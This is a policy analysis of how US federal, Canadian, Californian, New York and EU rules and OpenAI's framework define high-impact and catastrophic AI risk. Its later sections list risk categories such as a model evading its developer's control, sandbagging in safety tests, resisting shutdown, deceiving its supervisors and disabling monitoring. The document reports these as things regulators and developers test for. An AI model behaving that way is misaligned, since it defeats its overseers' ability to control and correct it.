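M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The earlier memorandum had the same basic design but used two classes, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, each with its own list. OMB published the draft of that memorandum on 1 November 2023 and the final version less than five months later, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). A list in a memorandum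 is much easier to update than Annex III of the EU AI Act, but a new administration can weaken it just as easily.

The new administration made exemptions easier. Under the 2024 rules, only the Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption. Doing so required a documented risk assessment beforehand and notice to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets a less senior official rebut it. Its main text requires the Chief AI Officer to report these decisions to OMB on request, but a table at the end calls for annual reports.

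The other change narrowed the test for which uses are covered. The 2024 lists covered uses in which AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while the 2025 list covers a use only if the AI's output is already a "principal basis" for what the agency does. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from Brookings, a Washington research institute, contrasts the two tests. The phrase "principal basis" is older than the 2025 list. Mondaq's *OMB issues memo to guide agency use of AI* (2024) quotes it from the earlier definition of safety-impacting AI.

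Suppose an agency uses AI to rank benefit claims by the likelihood of fraud, and an investigator then chooses which claims to pursue. The ranking significantly influences the outcome, so under the 2024 wording the agency had to justify any exemption. Under the 2025 wording it can argue that the investigator's judgement is the principal basis for the decision, so the presumption never applied and there is no exemption to justify. Read literally, M-25-21 presumes only that a listed use has significant effects. The presumption applies only once it is settled how much the AI contributes to the decision, which is the question agencies are most likely to dispute.

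### What the agencies reported

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and OMB combines them. OMB completed the 2025 edition in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 reporting agencies and Brookings counts 41, but both give the same number of high-impact uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report.

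In another 110 cases, an agency accepted that a use was presumed high-impact but then decided it was not. If all 445 high-impact uses were on the presumed list, agencies rebutted the presumption in about a fifth of listed cases. The share is higher if some of the 445 qualified under the definition alone.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, shows how unevenly agencies apply the high-impact label. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* gives these figures, from which the last column follows:

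| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | Under 1% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | Under 1% |

Agencies' different missions explain some of this. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes NASA as saying that most of its uses were in research and development, and that it had identified three as potentially high-impact and rejected them after an assessment. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain, since medical uses are on the list.

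According to Brookings, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, had a general policy of exempting any presumed high-impact use whose output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that many other agencies gave the same reason. She called the test "extremely narrow".

Wirtschafter also matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Most classifications of these uses stayed the same despite the change of wording. Of the uses that agencies had earlier classed as rights- or safety-impacting, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency again said that the output was not the principal basis. Eight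 uses gained the label.

### The same tool with two labels

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which is in the same department as ICE, interpreted the test differently. It classed uses as high-impact even though it noted that their output was not the "sole basis" for a decision. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact. Brookings says security concerns may explain some of these differences, but also suspects that offices interpreted the guidance differently.

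Agencies had little common procedure to follow. FedScoop reports that the Labor Department uses its own assessment form, while the Energy Department set up a working group on high-impact AI. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left it out of its inventory. The inspector general thought the model met OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but managers said it did not, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent.

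Central guidance can also weaken the presumption, as it has in hiring. The list includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM was itself exploring AI tools for the government's hiring websites, according to Robles's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026). ICE had labelled its own CV-screening tool, since retired, as high-impact. OPM may be right about many such tools, but an agency that relies on its advice has less reason to examine the tool it bought.

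The written reasons vary as much as the labels. Homeland Security revised its inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the versions. The department reclassified a visa database with facial recognition as not high-impact, explaining that officers used it as an advanced search tool. Customs and Border Protection also reclassified a mobile identity service for travellers as not high-impact, but gave no reason and deleted what it had previously published about the safeguards.

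OMB's instructions may have contributed to this. In M-25-21, OMB promised detailed guidance on public summaries of both exemptions and waivers. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) requires a summary of each waiver but does not mention summaries of the decisions that rebut the presumption.

### An agency as judge of its own case

All of this evidence comes from agencies that judge their own systems. No competitor complains when an agency exempts one, and no outside applicant demands the exemption that another office received. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. A company selling a product would gain more from an exemption than most civil servants do, so a regulator should expect more claims from industry, and also more challenges, which might force it to settle what "principal basis" means.

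The duties were also loosely enforced, so agencies had less incentive to avoid them. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A Treasury inspector general examined five high-impact uses at the tax agency and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). When the compliance deadline arrived in April 2026, several agencies revised their inventories, and some removed high-impact labels, FedScoop reported. The agencies may have been correcting mistakes, but the timing suggests that agencies look harder for exemptions once the label has consequences.

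The inventories have also been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for 2022. The figure of 110 is therefore best read as the number of exemptions that agencies disclosed, which would not include the Small Business Administration's fraud model.

### Canada's undefined term

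In June 2022, the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The act would have imposed duties on private companies for "high-impact systems", but it neither listed these systems nor set the criteria for identifying them. It left the criteria to later regulations, which the government expected to take about two years to prepare after the bill passed. Developers would have had to assess whether their systems met the criteria, and could have faced large fines for breaking the rules.

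Critics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing whom it covered. In November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a House of Commons committee amendments with seven initial classes:

- employment decisions
- decisions about providing services to individuals
- biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of online content
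- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- policing

The bill would have let Cabinet amend the list by regulation. It died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so neither version took effect.

Companies could not predict anything from the first draft. A bank or a hospital could have learned much more from the second, but that draft, like Annex III, focused on decisions about people. It would not have covered a protein-design model, a vulnerability finder or a grid controller unless someone used them for a listed purpose. The government could have closed that gap by regulation, without returning to Parliament.

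### What a presumption adds to a list

With a plain list, a harmless system in a listed class stays covered until someone amends the text. With a rebuttable presumption, coverage can end sooner, but the system's owner has to show that it shouldn't be covered.

M-25-21 reverses the burden of proof only weakly, because the official must put the exemption in writing but doesn't have to persuade anyone before it takes effect. The written record is still useful, since outsiders could count the exemptions and notice if one phrase was responsible for many of them. The EU's exemption under Article 6(3) also leaves a record, but M-25-21 lets an official argue from the general definition instead of four fixed conditions.

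Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would cover far too much as a final test, but it would work well as the trigger for a presumption, because officials could clear the harmless cases in a few written lines and the public would see which ones they had cleared.

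A federal power agency that bought the national grid controller from the first section would struggle to rebut the presumption that it is high-impact. The controller switches power lines by itself, so its output is the action, even if the agency calls it an optimiser. A similar controller for the solar panels on one federal office building might also fall within the category, which includes government facilities. An official could rule it out by explaining that a failure would only dim the lights.

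For the other two systems, much still depends on what the list covers. The presumed categories mention "cyber intrusions" only in the context of law enforcement. An agency that used the vulnerability finder on its own network could probably treat it as routine, because OMB includes managing security controls, like scheduling meetings, among the common uses of AI that agencies may report collectively. The category on biological agents looks broad enough to cover the protein-design model, but a government laboratory that used the model to study enzymes would normally be doing basic or applied research, which M-25-21 excludes before the presumption can apply.

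## State laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, describes a catastrophe and lists the ways a model might cause it, whereas the lists in M-25-21 and Canada's bill name uses of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

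SB 53 has no safe harbour for narrow systems. It applies to developers who train a large enough model, and its definition of catastrophic risk determines what they must assess and disclose. But a drafter could use the same definition as a carve-out. California's legislators also reworked the definition through two bills, and comparing the drafts shows what each phrase adds or removes.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

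SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that the bill does not set a particular standard for these disclosures. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million.

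The text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws. A catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the developer would materially contribute to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
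- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model takes one of three routes. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

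Under the three routes, helping someone make a weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a chain of hospitals, the attack falls outside all three, regardless of how many patients die.

The definition specifies the size of the harm precisely but not its likelihood. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of helping someone kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but the definition doesn't specify whether so small a chance is "material". The developer has to decide, so this part of the definition works as a general standard.

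SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. According to the Assembly committee, a loss in share value does not count as lost property.

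The exclusion for public information went through several versions. An early draft of the previous bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out that this might exempt a robot that stabbed people, since its maker could have stabbed them just as easily without it. The committee replaced the phrase with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, but acknowledged that such information might itself have come from another advanced AI. The text of SB 53 addresses this by requiring that the public source be something "other than a foundation model", though it may be hard to establish who or what wrote a given web page.

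### The clause at the end of SB 1047

The previous bill was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 was much stricter, because it would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

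The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined critical harm by listing three ways it could arise and adding a catch-all clause for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had considered an earlier version of the bill. The draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) examined in July 2025 already had no catch-all clause.

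| Version | People | Damage | Routes | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | $500 million | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous criminal conduct | "Other comparably severe threats" |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Weapons; conducting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or giving precise instructions for them; crimes with limited human oversight | Other grave harms of comparable severity |
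| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | Weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | None |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | Weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful oversight; evading control | None |

SB 1047's clause on other harms compared them with the three listed harms by severity rather than kind, which gave courts some reason not to limit the clause to similar harms. The bill also instructed courts to construe it liberally. A disaster unlike any of the three could therefore have counted if it was grave enough.

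### Why the clause disappeared

Neither Wiener's public statements on SB 53 nor the committee's September analysis explains why the clause was removed, so the reason has to be inferred from the objections and from how legislators justified the new list.

Industry groups had complained about the breadth of the old definition. In May 2024 the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) called the definition of hazardous capability too broad and mentioned "comparable severity" in passing. In August the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) objected that critical harms included "automated phishing campaigns" as well as weapons of mass destruction. But a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, which weakens the objection. The CCIA was also objecting mainly to a listed route to harm, so removing the catch-all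 would not have resolved its complaint.

In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, posted on the forum LessWrong, one participant was confident that judges would apply the law as written. A critic replied that a court could easily stretch a phrase like "other grave harms" without ignoring the text. The critic has a point, since even a judge who follows the text closely has to decide what "grave" means. American courts have also struck down some open-ended clauses as unconstitutionally vague.

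Newsom gave other reasons for his veto in the message that the committee quotes. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, while "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also said the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment. Neither objection supports a shorter list of harms, and the second could support a longer one.

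After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group, which advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already made possible. The committee justifies the three routes in SB 53 on this basis, arguing that each involves something that used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to a paper on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide them through making such a pathogen.

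This is probably the best available explanation. A clause based on severity alone leaves out what AI adds to the risk, so it fits poorly with a definition built on marginal risk. But the explanation is incomplete, because the drafters could have written a catch-all for any other grave harm that the model makes substantially easier to cause.

It is more surprising that legislators left the vague "grave harms" clause out of SB 53 because the law's new purpose had made the clause much less risky for developers. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as a set of disclosure duties that creates no new liability for harm. A developer who misread "grave harms" under SB 53 would usually have produced an incomplete document, while the same mistake under SB 1047 might have led to the release of a forbidden model.

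### From 100 people to 50

SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The figure of 100 people first appears in the drafts of SB 53, and by September 2025 the drafters had lowered it to 50.

The committee gives no reason for lowering the casualty figure, which makes the definition broader. It lists more than a dozen amendments that narrowed the bill in response to opponents, but this change is not among them. The drafters may have offered the lower figure in exchange for the other changes, but that is a guess.

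The other changes matter more. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, whereas the final law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. The July draft also applied its threshold to the total harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If an unsupervised model attacked four banks over a month and caused $300 million in damage at each, the $1.2 billion total would probably have met the July threshold. Under the final wording, a developer can argue that these were four separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

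On balance, the definition became narrower between July and September. The lower casualty figure extends it to incidents that kill or injure between 51 and 100 people by one of the three routes, but removing assistance with cyberattacks excludes attacks of any size in which a person stays in charge.

### Who can change the definition

SB 1047 would have let the state's Government Operations Agency update the computing thresholds by regulation each year, with a new board's approval. The agency could not have changed the definition of critical harm, although its dollar amounts would have risen with inflation. The definition also had a catch-all clause, which made amending it less urgent.

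The July draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to redefine which large developers it covered. The final law removed that power and instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether the legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply, whether outsiders can verify the result, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. These criteria are close to the qualities that Diver wanted in a rule.

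The law does not require anyone to carry out a similar review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", or to tell the legislature when a route is missing. Only the legislature can add one. The history of SB 53 suggests how long that might take. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and it took effect almost exactly a year later. That is quick for legislation, but legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. Recognising a new hazard would take additional time.

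New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes a similar approach. The California committee found that the version New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined risks and incidents similarly to SB 53. That version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York version also had no built-in procedure for revising who it covered. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York had finalised the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

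### Two tests in a row

SB 53 covers a danger only if it comes from a frontier model and the model would cause harm in one of the ways the law lists. A dangerous system that meets one of these conditions can still be excluded by the other.

| Case | Is it a frontier model? | Does it take a listed route? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model that helps someone to make a weapon | No | Yes, if the help is expert-level |
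| Vulnerability finder that a security team directs | No | No |
| National grid controller that makes a mistake | No | No |
| General-purpose model that a criminal directs through a cyberattack | Yes | No |
| General-purpose model that coaches someone through making a pathogen | Yes | Yes |

As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of possible AI catastrophes would come from frontier models, and 70 per cent of those would take a listed route. The law would then cover 42 per cent of possible catastrophes (0.6 × 0.7). Even a perfect list of routes would raise coverage only to 60 per cent, because the law would still leave out other models.

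The size test excludes every narrow system in the table. SB 53 covers only models that are very large, trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 did not require generality, so it could have covered a specialised model that used enough computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Its March 2024 draft also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as very large ones on common benchmarks.

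The size test excludes the kind of system that the committee cites to illustrate the danger of chemical weapons. In a 2022 experiment, researchers altered an AI system for drug design so that it searched for toxic molecules. In six hours it proposed 40,000 potential warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The example fits the first route well, but a specialised drug-design system is not a frontier model. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that this may require another law.

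The size test is easy for developers to apply and hard to evade, like the export entry on model weights. Fine-tuning counts toward the limit, so developers cannot stay below it by dividing training into stages. The drafters had seen from an early draft of SB 1047 that a looser boundary could fail. That draft exempted "derivative" models from most duties and defined them to include unmodified copies. The Assembly committee noticed that a developer could train a model, copy it to other machines and claim that the copy was exempt, so it made developers responsible for copies and derivatives as well.

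Relabelling is easier under the list of routes because much depends on whether human oversight is "meaningful". A company could assign one employee to approve hundreds of a model's actions an hour and then describe the model as supervised. An investigator could dispute that this oversight is meaningful, but only after someone had noticed the practice.

### The $2 billion blackout

Suppose the national grid controller misjudges a surge in demand while an operator is supervising it. The controller switches out the wrong lines, and half the state loses power for two days at a cost of $2 billion. SB 53 does not apply because the controller isn't a frontier model, but assume that it is one to isolate the effect of the other conditions.

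The risk was foreseeable because engineers know the harm a bad switching decision can cause. The controller materially contributed to the harm, which came from a single incident.

The damage condition is less certain. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, and SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, which it defines as "tangible or intangible property". If burnt-out equipment and spoiled goods account for $600 million and lost business for $1.4 billion, the developer can argue that the property damage was below the threshold. The July draft referred to "damage to rights in money or property", which might have included more of the lost business.

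Even if all $2 billion counts, the incident fails the last condition because it involved none of the three routes. The controller did not help anyone make a weapon. It was under supervision, and a switching mistake is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. It did not evade anyone's control, since the operator could have overruled it but saw the problem too late. If 60 hospital patients had died, the incident would have met the casualty threshold but still failed the last condition.

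Removing the operator would satisfy the second route's oversight condition but would not change the result, because the conduct would still be an error and not an attack or a crime. The third route might apply if the controller had failed to respond to a command to stop, though engineers could disagree about whether a program that freezes for ten seconds has evaded control or malfunctioned.

Under SB 1047, the blackout would also not have qualified through any of the three listed routes, but the catch-all clause could have covered it. The blackout cost four times the bill's $500 million threshold for cyberattacks, and a court could reasonably have found the harm comparable in severity. The other definition's lack of a catch-all clause is the difference that matters most in this case.

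### Clear duties and missing disasters

The main argument for closed routes is that a large developer can design tests for each one. It can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, whether the model can break into a network by itself, and whether it tries to disable its monitoring. No comparable test exists for "other grave harms". A developer who tried to cover everything would produce a long document of little use, and one who left something out could not be sure it had complied. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It is easier for developers to make accurate statements when they know what the term includes.

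The definition also affects employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another industry group, complained that even this wording was too subjective and asked for a "brightline threshold". Such a threshold would also help engineers decide whether to risk their careers by reporting an employer. But a closed list protects only those who report a listed danger, so an engineer who warned that a model was likely to crash the power grid by accident might not have this protection.

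Much of the evidence against a closed list of routes to harm comes from the committee's own analysis. It describes three groups of risk from frontier models: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from many people relying on the same few models. It warns that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures across health care or finance. The three routes in SB 53 cover parts of the first two groups, but not ordinary malfunctions or shared flaws. Legislators could have included these harms without foreseeing an unknown hazard, because their own staff had just described them.

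SB 53 sets a minimum, so the effect of its omissions depends partly on which other dangers developers choose to assess in their frameworks. But a company under commercial pressure has little reason to pay for tests that the law does not require. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce the law. These are more likely to expose a violation than a danger the law does not cover.

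The case for a closed list of routes is also weaker in SB 53 than in a plain list of domains. A list of domains needs narrow entries to keep out harmless systems such as the campus grid controller. SB 53 already excludes small harms with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so its routes could be broader. The drafters could add a fourth route for a frontier model that malfunctions while it controls critical infrastructure, a term SB 1047 had already defined. Developers could test for that, at least where they know a customer has connected the model to a power grid. A developer that sells general access to its model may not know this and would need to ask its customers or restrict such uses in its terms.

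## The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's risk categories

SB 53 covers only a fixed list of routes to catastrophe, so it gives developers no reason to look for other kinds of disaster. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, must assess four named risks and also search for more. OpenAI similarly tracks a few named dangers and has committed to reviewing that list periodically against written criteria.

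### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's Annex III lists uses, which doesn't work well for a general-purpose model that customers can put to almost any use. The Act has separate rules for these models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
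- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

This is a general standard, and it is looser than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it gives no number of deaths or dollars. The first condition limits it most, since a harm that much weaker models cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however bad it is. As the leading models improve, an unchanged older model's capabilities may stop counting as high-impact even though it is as dangerous as before. A carve-out for narrow systems should avoid this problem by defining danger in absolute terms.

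Developers can usually tell whether the strict rules apply to them, because Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Working out which risks they must then assess is harder, and the Code is meant to help with this. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published the final text of its safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). Markus Anderljung, one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs, had earlier co-written the paper on principles and rules for frontier AI discussed in the first section. Signing the Code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers who don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

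### How a signatory identifies risks

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. The assessment starts with a three-step search for risks.

1. The signatory compiles a list of candidate risks under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, critical infrastructure, privacy, economic security and the concentration of power. It must also take into account serious incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
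2. It analyses the nature and possible sources of each candidate. Three essential characteristics repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Six others count towards a finding: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, strikes quickly, sets off further risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. The possible sources include 14 capabilities, such as controlling physical systems, and 10 tendencies, such as "colluding" with other AI systems.
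3. It decides which of the candidates are systemic risks.

Whatever the search turns up, the signatory must also assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the discovery of software flaws.
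- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The signatory then has to write scenarios for each risk it has identified, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer has to repeat the search for hazards for new models, except where earlier findings still hold. A new hazard could therefore come under the Code at the next release without anyone amending the text. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. The Commission, by contrast, set hypothetical risks aside in its first review of Annex III.

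Suppose a signatory's general-purpose model controls a national electricity grid, as in the blackout that fell outside SB 53. The first step should cover this risk, since critical infrastructure is among the examples. The second step also suggests that the risk is systemic, because blackouts happen fast and set off other failures. But the company could argue that grid software failed long before advanced AI existed, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A grid engineer might answer that no utility would let a weaker model control the whole network. Under the Code, signatories are to resolve such doubts in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm. The first decision therefore falls to the company, which has an interest in the answer.

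### From six named risks to four

The drafters shortened the list of named risks between the first and second drafts. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists six types of risk in the first draft and notes that the draft suggested there might be others, such as risks to public health. Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* gives the same six and adds that the drafters asked stakeholders open questions about the list. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists five in the second draft.

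| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as loss of human oversight | Named |
| Manipulation | Named, if large-scale | Named, if large-scale | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Named, if large-scale and illegal | Named, if large-scale and illegal | An example for the search |

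The drafters removed the separate entry for automated AI research, but the final text's description of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other AI. None of the four named risks includes discrimination.

In comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights organisation, asked the drafters to broaden the entry on discrimination by deleting "large-scale" and "illegal". It objected to "large-scale" because the word might lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and to "illegal" because it is unclear how existing discrimination law applies to these models. The drafters instead moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list in the third draft, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

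The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says in its introduction that the drafters concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. CDT attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, in which a risk must result from high-impact capabilities. The words "specific to" support that reading, since a small model that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as a large one. But CDT points out that recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy as examples of systemic risk. The definition also refers to a model's reach, and a biased model does more damage the more employers use it. The legislators apparently expected at least some discrimination to count as a systemic risk.

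The final Code lists non-discrimination and privacy among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for systemic risks. A company can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk for its model, and go no further. If discrimination were a named risk, the company would have to test the model for it and justify the result.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI argues for leaving another of the Code's risks, manipulation, out of its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April. The framework sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which are far higher thresholds than those in SB 53.

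OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The last column gives an example of what each criterion can exclude.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | A danger that nobody can explain step by step |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | A danger nobody can yet test for |
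| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the severe-harm threshold | A local power cut |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve at that scale or cost without frontier AI, using for example the tools of 2021 | Fraud that criminals already commit as cheaply by hand |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Slow damage that a government could still repair |

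The fixed date in the fourth criterion is a sensible precaution. If OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, a danger could stop being "net new" because a competitor had released a model that posed it. The limit on SB 53's exclusion for public information serves the same purpose.

Since April 2025 OpenAI has tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

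Five "Research Categories" could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
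- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that supervise it
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

### Persuasion and nuclear weapons leave the tracked list

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until the 2025 revision. It removed the category, arguing that the risks do not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It now handles persuasion through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

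Three months later, the final Code named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The two definitions explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI counts casualties and economic damage, while the AI Act also counts harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a rigged election could easily qualify under the Act without reaching OpenAI's threshold. Someone who thinks OpenAI was wrong could challenge it on its own definition by trying to show that a manipulation campaign might kill thousands of people.

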